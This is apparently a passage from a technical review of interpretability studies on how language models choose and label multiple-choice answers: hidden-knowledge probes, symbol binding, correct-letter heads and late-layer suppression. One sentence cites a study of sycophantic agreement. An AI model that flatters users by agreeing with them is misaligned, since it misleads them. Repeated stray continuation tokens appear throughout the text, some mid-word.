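For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Chance probably doesn't explain this. The published counts for the spouse questions imply more than 200 candidates per question, so a random scorer would rank the right one first less than 1 percent of the time. The training data also made this result less likely, because the probe's examples of right answers were the model's own first choices. A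 probe that had only learned to detect probable answers would have given a low score to an answer the model never generated.

The probe was much less effective at choosing among the answers the model did generate. Taking its top-scoring candidate gave 23.7 percent accuracy, compared with 21.2 percent for the model's default answer. The samples included a right answer for 44.3 percent of questions, so the probe scored a wrong answer highest in nearly half of those cases.

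### What carries over to listed options

The answers that never came up in 1,000 samples have no direct counterpart in multiple choice, because the prompt lists the right answer and the model doesn't have to produce it from memory. The model's task is closer to P(True), where it judges an answer that someone else supplies.

P(True) was the best external method in every test, so the 40 percent average gap is between the probe and the model's own judgement of supplied answers. A similar gap could therefore occur when the options are listed. But P(True) scores one candidate at a time, while a lettered prompt lets the model compare them. K also gives partial credit, which a multiple-choice test doesn't. If the correct answer is mercury and a method ranks it above copper and zinc but below tin, K is 2/3 even though the method's top answer is wrong.

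The questions differ too. These models answered only about a fifth of the *Inside-Out* questions correctly by default, while the models Park and colleagues tested got 55 to 91 percent right on the knowledge sets. Hidden knowledge may be more common for obscure facts than for exam material. Researchers could test this by turning the *Inside-Out* questions into lettered multiple-choice questions, with the model's own wrong answers as the other options, and training a probe on those prompts.

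### Recalled errors look like recalled facts

Sometimes a model retrieves the wrong answer. It might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together, although he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether hidden states distinguish such errors from correct answers.

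They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B short factual prompts and sorted the errors by how strongly each depended on the subject of the sentence. To measure this, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and recorded how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama, 1,406 of 8,787 errors, or 16 percent, were associated. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, the share was about 29 percent.

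The researchers then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The figures are AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, associated errors | Llama, other errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. On the metals question, a model might choose tin because it strongly associates tin with melting easily. Its hidden state could then look much like the state behind a correct answer, so a probe would have little basis for correcting it.

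The conclusion is somewhat too strong. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above guessing, so Llama's states contain some information about truth that the answer's probability lacks. The last-token probe used only the final layer, and a probe on an earlier layer might have done better. The researchers also defined the two kinds of error by a difference in the model's internal processing, so part of the contrast comes from how they sorted the errors.

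The result is compatible with *Inside-Out* because the two studies probe different things. Cheang and colleagues probed the model's state just before it answered and compared states across questions. Gekhman and colleagues added each candidate answer to the prompt and compared candidates for the same question. A model about to output "Chicago" may be in a state typical of correct recall, yet a probe might still score "Honolulu" higher once the model has processed that answer. Multiple-choice questions are closer to the second setup, since the model processes all the listed options before it replies.

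### Misconceptions in the hidden state before any option appears

Hidden states can also contain information about likely errors before the model has processed any of the options. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) showed this in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* using Eedi, a set of school mathematics questions whose wrong options are labelled with the misconceptions behind them. In one question, students have to solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7. The label for the wrong option 2 ≤ n describes a student who repeats an operation instead of using its inverse.

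The researchers tested six models, each with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on the 23 misconceptions that had at least 15 examples. Linear probes identified the misconception 41 to 47 percent of the time from the question and a wrong option, and 40 to 45 percent of the time from the question alone. Always naming the most common misconception would be correct 9.6 percent of the time.

This doesn't establish that the models were about to make these errors. Some misconceptions occur mainly with certain kinds of question, so a probe can narrow down the likely mistakes just by detecting that a question involves solving equations. The prompts also included a line naming the topic, although the researchers tested the probes on topics left out of training. The labels describe students' errors, and the researchers neither checked whether the models make the same ones nor edited the hidden states to test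 their influence.

The probes were much worse at judging whether an option was correct. They were right for 74 to 79 percent of options, and a probe that called every option wrong would score 75 percent. But this accuracy is a poor measure of recovery, because a probe that always gave the right option a 40 percent chance and each of the other three 20 percent would call all four wrong, score 75 percent, and still rank the right option first every time. The probes' macro-F1, which counts right and wrong options equally, was 0.58 to 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5, so the hidden states contained some information about correctness.

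Information about correctness also appeared later in the network, with correctness probes coming close to their best performance 57 to 96 percent of the way through, compared with 28 to 53 percent for misconception probes. We would expect this order if the wording of a question reveals which mistakes are likely, while judging an option requires some calculation.

### Unfinished calculations

Qwen 2.5 7B scored 91.6 percent on GSM8K with free-form answers but only 47.8 percent when it had to choose an option immediately. The knowledge probe that Park and colleagues trained recovered little of the difference, probably because the model had not finished the calculation.

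In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. A model that writes out its work can first produce 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and then use the 9 to calculate 9 × 2 = 18. If it must answer at once, it has to complete both steps in one pass through its layers.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested the same two models as Park and colleagues on GSM8K without answer options. Combining the two studies gives a rough check on how much of the multiple-choice score comes from guessing. The third column assumes a model picks the correct option when it could have produced the number directly, and otherwise guesses among four options.

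| Model | Direct answer, no options | Expected with options | Actual with options | Written reasoning, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 31.5 | 32.6 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8 | 39.9 | 47.8 | 89.2 |

Llama's lettered score almost exactly matches this simple model's prediction. Qwen scores about 8 points higher, perhaps because it can rule out implausible numbers. The comparison is only approximate because the prompts differed between the studies, but it suggests that most of the wrong letters came from problems the models hadn't solved yet.

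### Copying states from written reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas also used activation patching to test what the written reasoning adds. They ran each problem twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. Then they copied a single hidden state from the reasoning into the last prompt position of the answer-only run, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

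At least one copied state led Llama to the right answer on 99.5 percent of the problems, including many where the written reasoning had gone wrong. But the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers, or roughly 3,000 patches per problem for a solution of typical length. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 percent of the patches still produced the right answer.

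After the patch, Llama was right 62.5 percent of the time when it wrote a full solution, but only 10.8 percent when it gave just the answer, close to its 8.7 percent without any patch. The copied states thus helped mainly when they led the model to write out the reasoning that the prompt had told it to skip.

The position of the copied token supports this explanation. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6 percent of the time and those from the last quarter 22.0 percent. If the states carried finished results, the late ones should have worked best. When the model gave a bare answer, however, late states did better, at 15.3 against 9.1 percent, so some of them probably contained the result itself.

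Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 reasoning tasks, many of them with listed options or yes-or-no answers. For each question, they sorted the states from the written reasoning into those whose patch gave the right answer and those whose patch didn't. They averaged each group and computed a direction:

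d = average of the successful states − 0.5 × average of the failed states

Finally, they rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, keeping its length the same. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Written reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Direct answer, rotated along the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
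| Direct answer, rotated toward the average of the failed states | 9 | 16 |
| Direct answer, rotated along the average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |

The rotated models did better than the same models did with written reasoning, while producing about a tenth as much text. But the method needs the correct answer to sort the states. If the right option is C, it collects states that made the model output C and averages them. That average might well make the model output C even if nothing in the model favoured C. A useful control would be to build a direction for a wrong option in the same way and see whether the model outputs that option just as reliably.

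The gain disappears without the answer to the specific question being tested. The average direction for a task brought no improvement, even on the questions used to compute it. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy didn't change. The 85 and 86 percent figures therefore don't show that the right answers were already present when the models replied directly.

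On the arithmetic tasks, the rotated models still had to write out their calculations. Llama wrote an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K, compared with about one for a direct answer. On one problem, it answered 121 directly before the rotation, but afterward it wrote out a sum and reached 71.

The study's linear probe does generalise to questions left out of its training, distinguishing successful from failed states with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The successful states must have something in common, though on arithmetic it could just be that they lead the model to write out steps.

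### When a reasoning model's choice becomes readable

Researchers can follow a choice as it develops in models trained to reason in writing before they answer. Boppana and colleagues did this with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the final letter in three ways: with the pooled probe, by interrupting the model and making it answer, and by giving the text so far to another language model.

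On questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, the probe predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose at almost the same rate as the accuracy of the language model that had only the text.

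Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance even on MMLU, and its accuracy did not rise sharply until the second half of the reasoning.

On the easier questions, interrupting the model also revealed its final choice early. The model could therefore already output most of the choices that the probe could read, so these early predictions are not evidence of a knowledge-prediction gap.

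Boppana and colleagues trained the probe to predict the model's final choices, not the correct answers. Its high accuracy on MMLU therefore shows only that the choice could be read from the hidden states, whether it was right or wrong. On a question about the output of a Python 3 command, the probe first predicted an option that would fit Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent. The prediction changed at the 38th step, when DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions. Until then, the probe had read from the hidden states an answer that the model went on to reject.

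## Is the right option chosen but attached to the wrong letter?

Some models identify the right option but can't give its letter, though researchers have seen this mainly in weak or partly trained models. More capable models seem to select a position in the list first and convert it to a letter later. A model could select the right position on a given question and convert it to the wrong letter, but the main studies of these steps examine answers the models got right, so they don't measure how often this happens.

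### Naming the colour but not its letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues built a task that tests little besides symbol binding. Each question states a fact and then asks for it, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The options here are yellow and three other colours from a set of ten. When the researchers left out the options and asked for the colour in words, every model they tested answered every question correctly, so any failure on the lettered version must come from the format.

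For the lettered version, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave three worked examples, put the right colour on each of the four lines in turn, and used three sets of symbols: A to D, 1 to 4, and the letters Q, Z, R and X. A model's score is its average over the four lines with the set of symbols it handles worst. Some models did badly on this test, but many others scored at or near 100 percent and still did much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. The researchers therefore attribute those models' remaining errors to the difficulty of the questions.

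*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside models, used similar colour questions without worked examples. The models wrote their answers freely. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Colour copying | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 100 | 73 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 79 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 93 | 79 |
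| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-2 Small scores far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, presumably because it often writes something other than an answer letter. Llama does slightly worse at copying a colour than at answering school science questions, so its eight percent failure rate can't reflect a general inability to use letters. The two small models make no binding errors on colours but get more than 40 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions wrong.

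A model that copies colours perfectly may still attach answers to the wrong letters on other tasks. In the colour task, one option repeats a word from the question, so the model can strongly prefer it. On the metals question, the model might prefer mercury to tin only slightly, and a mechanism that works for strong preferences could fail for weak ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that in the fully trained base version of Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the right letter's score was lower and more variable on harder benchmarks than on colours, even when the model answered correctly.

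Olmo also had a real binding failure early in training. The researchers tested copies of the model saved over its roughly 652,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100 percent between steps 80,000 and 100,000. Before that rise, its letter answers on any benchmark are very weak evidence of what it knew.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found a similar failure in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They asked the models which of four options matched a given word. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters did no better than chance. Their average loss equalled that of a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of one quarter, so they had evidently learned to answer with one of the letters but not to choose the right one. Only the 70-billion-parameter model could do the task.

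The failure lowered the 7B model's MMLU score only a little, because its accuracy was low even when it did not have to choose a letter. It scored 26 percent when the researchers compared letters and 32 percent when they compared the texts of the options, while the 70B model scored 68 and 65 percent. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that binding appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a network. The perfect score of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a model 140 times smaller, supports this explanation.

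### Consistency across orders

The term "symbol binding" comes from Robinson and Wingate (2022), *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They measured it on ordinary questions by asking each one with its options in every possible order, which makes 24 prompts for four options. The score is the share of prompts in which the model picks its most frequent choice, with choices counted by text rather than by letter. If a model picks mercury in 18 of the 24 orders, it scores 75 percent. If it always outputs B, it scores 25 percent, because each option is on line B in six of the orders.

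A model that picks tin in all 24 orders scores 100 percent even if tin is wrong, so the measure doesn't test whether answers are correct. A low score can have several causes. For example, a model that matches every option to its letter correctly but rates tin and mercury about equally likely may switch between them when the order changes.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, give two reasons for wrong answers. Either the model fails to identify the right option, or it identifies the option but outputs a letter it is biased toward, which they attribute to weak binding between options and letters. The second reason covers two failures. The model may link the right option to the wrong letter, or it may link them correctly but have a stronger bias toward another letter. Reordering the options can reveal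 instability, but distinguishing these two failures requires examining the network's internal states.

### Where the network settles on a letter

To find the layer at which a successful model commits to a letter, Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the last token's hidden state between two runs that listed the same options in different orders. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the answer switched to the other run's letter only when the patched-in state came from layer 24 or later. The same layer was decisive on HellaSwag, although layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect there. When the researchers patched attention heads one at a time, a single head accounted for the effect at layer 24.

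Vocabulary projection shows the letter a little later, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29. The feed-forward networks raise the scores of all four letters about equally, while attention creates the difference between them. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 attention heads contribute noticeably to any answer letter.

The process changes when the options have unusual labels. With Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's projected states give noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though those letters aren't labels in the prompt. At layer 29, the probability shifts abruptly to the right symbol. The same shift happens in Qwen 2.5 1.5B at layer 23 of 28. Patching also shows the switch at layer 29 in Olmo. A state copied from a prompt with unusual letters makes the model output the new symbol only from that layer onward, five layers later than with A to D.

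With the labels 1 to 4, the letters A to D never gain much probability. But when the researchers kept the right answer on the same line and changed only the labels from letters to numbers, patching again pointed to layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If so, a model given the metals question with the labels Q, Z, R and X could represent "third" at layer 24 and then fail to retrieve R. The patching experiments don't show whether this happens, because they include only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions.

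### Correct-letter heads

Lieberum and colleagues had proposed a similar mechanism a year earlier. They studied Chinchilla 70B on six MMLU topics where it did especially well. The model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward networks, but 45 of these components supplied 80 percent of the direct positive contributions to the right letter's score. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one run into another carried over most of the model's accuracy.

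Among the 45 were the correct-letter heads. From the last token, they attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. But the hidden state at C can't depend on "mercury", which comes after it, so the information about which letter to attend to has to come from the last token. The researchers' preliminary answer involves other heads, which they call content gatherers. On the metals question, the whole process would run like this:

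1. A content gatherer attends from the last token to the end of "mercury" and copies information to the last position.
2. A correct-letter head turns this information into a query that amounts to "third label in the list".
3. The query matches the key at C, because C is the third label.
4. The head copies the identity of that label, and the score of C rises.

The select-and-copy heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues found resemble the content gatherers, since both attend to the ends of the options.

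To test the second and third steps, Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads to three dimensions, which didn't hurt the heads' performance on MMLU. The keys of the four letters formed tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed toward the same corners but were much more spread out, which they tentatively attribute to the model's uncertainty about the answer. A query between the second and third clusters could then produce B even if mercury had a slight lead.

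When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, the reduced queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to combine a general feature for an item's place in a list with something specific to the usual letters. Chinchilla did poorly with numbers as labels, even without intervention. Almost all of the 45 components had a negative overall effect when the right answer was B, which remains unexplained.

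### A position that points to a letter

Mueller and colleagues tested the idea of a stored position more directly. They changed the order of the options, the letters, or both, then copied hidden states from the changed prompt into the original. Suppose that the changed version of the metals question has mercury on the first line and the labels K, M, P and T, so that the right output there is K. The original has mercury on the third line, labelled C. After the copy, the model's output on the original prompt depends on what the copied state contains:

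| The copied state carries | Output on the original prompt |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer | C |
| a position ("first") | A |
| a finished letter | K |

An output of A would be striking, because A is not the right answer to either prompt. It would mean the model took the position from one prompt and the letter at that position from the other.

The experiments tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy and colour copying, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B on colour copying only. When the whole state was copied, the output matched the position account in 68–99 percent of cases at the best layer. Copying only a few directions trained to carry the position raised the match to 84–100 percent. At other layers, the copied state carried the finished letter almost perfectly.

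The higher figures are less independent of the hypothesis because the directions were trained, but copying a whole state involves no such training. The figures average over all three kinds of change. If copying had no effect, the results would still match the position account when only the letters differ. If the copied state carried the answer letter itself, they would match when only the order differs. Neither explanation would produce a match in all three cases, so high averages are good evidence that some states carry a position.

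Here too, the researchers removed every question that the model got wrong in either version. They mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

### Probing for the choice and then for the letter

Patching only the last token can miss a choice that the model makes at an earlier token. Wong and colleagues therefore trained probes at several tokens in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using the 2,365 four-option questions in ARC-Easy.

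A yes-or-no probe at the line break after each option predicted whether the model would choose that option. Its accuracy rose through the middle layers and stayed high to the end of the network. Without retraining, the same probe perfectly separated right from wrong options in the later layers of both models on colour questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?" Because the probe works on both science and colour questions, the rating it reads is probably not tied to the vocabulary of either.

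Next, they trained four-way probes on the tokens after the full list of options. At the line break after the last option, the model's choice was already readable in the middle layers. At the tokens of the answer prompt, which ended in "Answer: (", it became readable only in later layers, where accuracy rose sharply.

To find out whether these probes read a position or a letter, Wong and colleagues ran them, without retraining, on prompts with the letters shuffled and the options left in place. The metals question might then look like this:

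> C. copper
> A. tin
> D. mercury
> B. zinc

The right output is now D. In training, the probe's third class corresponded to both the third line and the letter C, and its fourth class to both the fourth line and the letter D.

| The probe reads | Class it picks | Judged by position (third) | Judged by letter (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the position | third | right | wrong |
| the letter | fourth | wrong | right |

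A random shuffle leaves an option's letter unchanged a quarter of the time, so even a probe that detects only position should score about 25 percent when judged by letter.

Probes at the end of the option list stayed accurate in the middle layers when scored by position, but their accuracy collapsed at every layer when scored by letter. For probes near the answer, accuracy by letter approached 100 percent in the late layers, and accuracy by position collapsed. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and then attach the letter. The end-of-list probes must be reading the option's place in the list, because four fixed classes can't represent "mercury" on one question and "photosynthesis" on another.

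These probes predict the model's choice, so if the model chooses tin, a perfect probe outputs "second", whether or not the model also encoded that mercury was correct. The paper's notation defines one target as the correct option, but its text describes the targets as the model's own selections.

The study doesn't analyse errors, so it doesn't count binding failures. A researcher could count them by training a knowledge probe at the end of the list and checking the questions the model gets wrong. If the probe picks the third position and the model outputs B, for example, that would be a possible binding failure. The high accuracy of the existing probes suggests that such mismatches are uncommon on ARC-Easy, because an early state couldn't predict the output well if the model often chose one option and then output another option's letter. But these are easy questions, and a probe can also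 learn to predict mistakes that follow a regular pattern.

### Which signals affect the answer?

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the probes detect. They measured the effect of each patch as

faithfulness = (patched − changed) / (original − changed)

The terms are the scores of the original prompt's answer letter in the original run, in the run with the changed prompt, and in the changed run after the patch. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original score.

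Copying only the part of the hidden state that lies along the four-way probe's directions had almost no effect at the end of the list, where the choice was clearly readable, or at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply, to values above 1, only at the last token before the letter.

A researcher could therefore read the model's choice right after the list without finding the signal that produces the answer. The model might use different directions from the probe, or it might not use the signal there at all and instead compare the options again from the last token. Correct-letter heads and content gatherers would allow this second comparison, because they attend directly to the individual options.

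Patching the hidden states at the ends of individual options supports this. Wong and colleagues patched the right option and the one it had swapped with, copying either the whole state or only its component along the yes-or-no probe's direction. They matched options between the two prompts either by text or by letter.

| Model | What differs between the prompts | Direction, paired by text | Direction, paired by letter | Whole state, paired by text | Whole state, paired by letter |
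|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | letters | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | order of the texts | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | letters | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | order of the texts | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Copying along the single direction works only when the researchers pair the options by letter. They take this as a sign that the feature is tied to the symbol. A simpler explanation is that the direction holds a rating of each option. Suppose mercury is C in the original prompt and B in the changed one, where C is now tin. Pairing by text gives mercury the high rating it already has, so the output doesn't change. Pairing by letter swaps the two ratings, so tin gets the high one and the model moves toward C. On either explanation, changing one number per option shifts the output substantially, so the models use these ratings.

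The whole-state results complicate the idea that the model attaches the letter late. In the first and third rows, the texts stay on their lines and only the letters differ, so pairing by text replaces the state after "B. mercury" with the state after "C. mercury". The output moves most or all of the way to C, even though C now labels tin. The state after an option must therefore already contain information about its letter, which the model later uses. The model apparently does part of the binding while processing the list, and the probes at the end of the list don't detect it.

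The paper says that when the option texts have swapped places, copying whole states works better if the options are paired by text. This is true of Llama, where pairing by text scores 0.70 against 0.18, but not of Qwen, where it scores 0.71 against 0.91.

### When the options come before the question

A LessWrong post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that models can't choose answers mainly by rating how correct each option is at the point where it ends. If the prompt lists copper, tin, mercury and zinc before it asks which metal is liquid, the hidden state after "mercury" can't indicate that mercury is right, because the model hasn't processed the question yet. The same problem can arise when the question comes first. If it asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't rate the first hand until it reaches the second.

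Yet some models can answer when the options come before the question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 98.6 percent on ARC-Easy with the question first and 91.8 percent with the options first. The post compares the attention heads that contribute most directly to the right letter in each format, for this model and for two smaller Llama models on simpler tasks. The lists are nearly identical, and the most important heads rank the same in both formats.

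The argument rules out ratings at the ends of the options as a complete explanation, but it is weaker evidence about what models do when the question comes first. The comparison covers only heads with a large direct effect on the output, and those would mostly belong to the last step, in which the model retrieves a letter. Two different ways of choosing an option could feed the same correct-letter heads. In Chinchilla, the most prominent content gatherer had a small direct effect and a large indirect one, so a list of heads selected by direct effect could miss it. The post acknowledges that a rating could work through indirect effects.

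The three test cases were also selected for accuracy of at least 90 percent in both orders. In other cases from the post, putting the options first reduced accuracy much more, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 91.6 to 55.2 percent on one type of question. A model that relies partly on ratings at the option ends should lose accuracy this way. If a probe finds no signal at the option ends, the model may still find the answer by comparing the options later.

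### Binding errors with the right value still readable

The studies so far mostly trace correct answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) examines errors, although its task has no lettered options. Each prompt assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler text after each. The model must then give the word assigned to KEY1, which is one of about 50 single-token words. To make the task harder, the researchers repeated the wrong word 12 times in the filler.

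With a filler length of 256 tokens, Qwen 2.5 3B gave the right word on 20.0 percent of trials. In 64.1 percent of its errors, it gave another candidate word, which the researchers call a binding error. In the rest, it wrote something not among the candidates. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last token's final hidden state, using half of the 800 trials. On the binding errors in the other half, the probe picked the right word 73.9 percent of the time.

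The probe did worse in three harder settings. It recovered 39.0 percent of the binding errors with 512 tokens of filler. In a second task, where the prompt assigns three words to the same key and asks for the first, the probe recovered 35.4 percent at 256 tokens and 12.4 percent at 512.

Karim and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of about 2 percent, the odds of picking the right word out of 50. That baseline is too low for the first task because the prompt assigns only two words, so if the model wrongly outputs the second, the first must be right. The question in the published template is also always about KEY1, so the probe could learn to report the first word without using the question. The model's second choice would be a better baseline.

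Halfway through the network, a probe on the same token recovered only 8.3 percent of the binding errors, so the right word wasn't yet linearly readable there. It was readable in the final hidden state, which is followed only by the rescaling and the output matrix. In these cases, the output matrix gave another word a higher score despite this information.

The researchers also copied component outputs into failing runs from successful ones, in which random filler replaced the repeated wrong word. In Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, copying the attention output at layer 33 recovered 18 percent of the right word's lost lead over its competitor. Copying the feed-forward output at layer 35 increased the deficit by 20 percent. The paper concludes that late attention restores the right binding and late feed-forward networks corrupt it. The claim about feed-forward networks doesn't follow. If they had caused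 the errors, replacing their outputs with those from successful runs should have helped. The result suggests that attention in the failing runs brought too little of the right information to the last token.

Repeating the right assignment every 128 tokens nearly eliminated the errors in the first task. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen 2.5 3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Options in a multiple-choice prompt are usually much closer to the answer, so these errors should be rarer there. Results differed in a more natural version of the task, with answer choices in random order. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 43.5 percent with no filler and 43.0 percent with 2,048 tokens. Gemma 2 9B improved from 33 to 82 percent as the filler grew, while the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 49 percent to zero.

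## Do later layers override a right answer?

On ordinary four-option questions, later layers usually make a model's answers more accurate. Most of the evidence that later layers override a right answer comes from prompts that push the model toward a wrong one, or from tasks without listed options. Tulchinskii and colleagues proposed that models handle some questions better in their middle layers and that later layers then make the result worse. This is a version of an older idea, for which papers usually give too little evidence.

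### What would count as suppression

Suppose again that the model outputs B on the metals question. To show that later layers suppressed the right answer, a researcher has to establish three things:

1. At some middle layer, C has a higher score than the other letters.
2. By the last layer, B has overtaken C.
3. Removing or replacing the components that act in between puts C back in the lead.

The researcher also has to choose the middle layer in advance. In early layers the projected order of the letters is close to random. If ten layers each ranked the four letters independently at random, C would come first in at least one of them 94 percent of the time. Real layers aren't independent, but searching each question for a layer where the right option comes first would still produce many false cases of suppression.

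A falling curve in vocabulary projection doesn't prove that later layers overrode a right answer either, because the projection applies a matrix made for the last layer to every layer. For example, Olmo's middle layers gave some probability to the letters A to D even when the options were labeled with other letters. A researcher who tracked only A would therefore see its score rise and fall even though the model hadn't lost a right answer. The projection can also miss signals that affect the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found information that changed the answer several layers before the answer lay along the directions that the output matrix reads.

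Restoring the right answer doesn't by itself show that later layers had overridden it. Copying in a hidden state from a run where the model answered correctly may also copy in the answer. Removing a component that always favours B will correct some wrong answers but spoil others where B was right, so the test has to count both.

### False demonstrations

The idea that models compute a right answer and then override it goes back largely to *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). The researchers gave older open models up to 40 worked examples of a text classification task, such as labelling sentences as positive or negative, with all the labels consistently swapped. These tasks don't list answer options. They then projected each layer's state onto the vocabulary, which they treat as stopping the model at that layer (early exit).

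Accuracy was about the same with false examples as with correct ones up to a critical layer. After that layer, it kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones. The researchers corrected for any fixed preference for one label, so such a preference can't explain this. On two-class tasks, they did so by comparing each label's probability with its median over the dataset. They also set the later layers to zero, or zeroed only the attention heads or feed-forward networks in those layers. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets.

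| Model | False labels, full model | Later layers removed | Only later heads removed | Only later feed-forward removed | Correct labels, full model | Later layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Removing the later layers of GPT-J recovered 10 of the 28 points lost to false labels, and the attention heads accounted for nearly all of that gain. The other two models gained at most 4 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

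Halawi and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. On a toy task, they picked the five GPT-J heads that attended most selectively to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. Setting these five to zero narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with false examples and prompts with correct ones by an average of 38.9 percent on the 14 real datasets, and accuracy with correct examples fell little. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, while random sets of five heads raised neither score more than the other on average.

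So GPT-J meets all three requirements on these tasks. But the prompt contained 40 examples with swapped labels, so the "wrong" answer is the one that continues the pattern. When the examples were correct, removing the later layers changed average accuracy by no more than about 1.5 points in any of the three models. The effect also depended on meaningful labels. When "Positive" and "Negative" were replaced with A and B on one dataset, early exit no longer beat chance, so the result may not extend to prompts answered with a letter.

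### When every example has the same label

A more extreme version of this experiment produces a much steeper fall. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. This too is classification by example, not multiple choice. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the projection scored "dog" above "cat" on about 100 percent of questions at layers 9 to 11, and on none by layer 14.

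The control weakens this result considerably. With a balanced mix of cat and dog labels, accuracy was also about 100 percent at layers 9 to 11, then dropped to 49 percent, about what guessing would give. The simpler explanation is that the projection at layers 9 to 11 may have favoured the word "dog" whatever the description said. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so this bias would give 100 percent accuracy in both conditions. If those layers did distinguish dogs from cats, later layers would be overriding correct answers even when no label was misleading. Reading the same layers on descriptions of cats would test whether they did.

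Liu argues that comparing the two conditions cancels any bias in the projection, and that the causal claim depends on the patching test. The comparison shows that the labels affect the later layers, but not that the middle layers had found the answer. In the patching test, Liu replaced the attention outputs at five layers with those from a run with suitable labels, which recovered 89 percent of the difference in the probability of "dog". Three of the five were layers 7, 9 and 10, which come before the fall, and the copied outputs came from a run whose examples included the word "dog" as a label. The patch could therefore have supplied the answer instead of allowing the model to output one it had already found.

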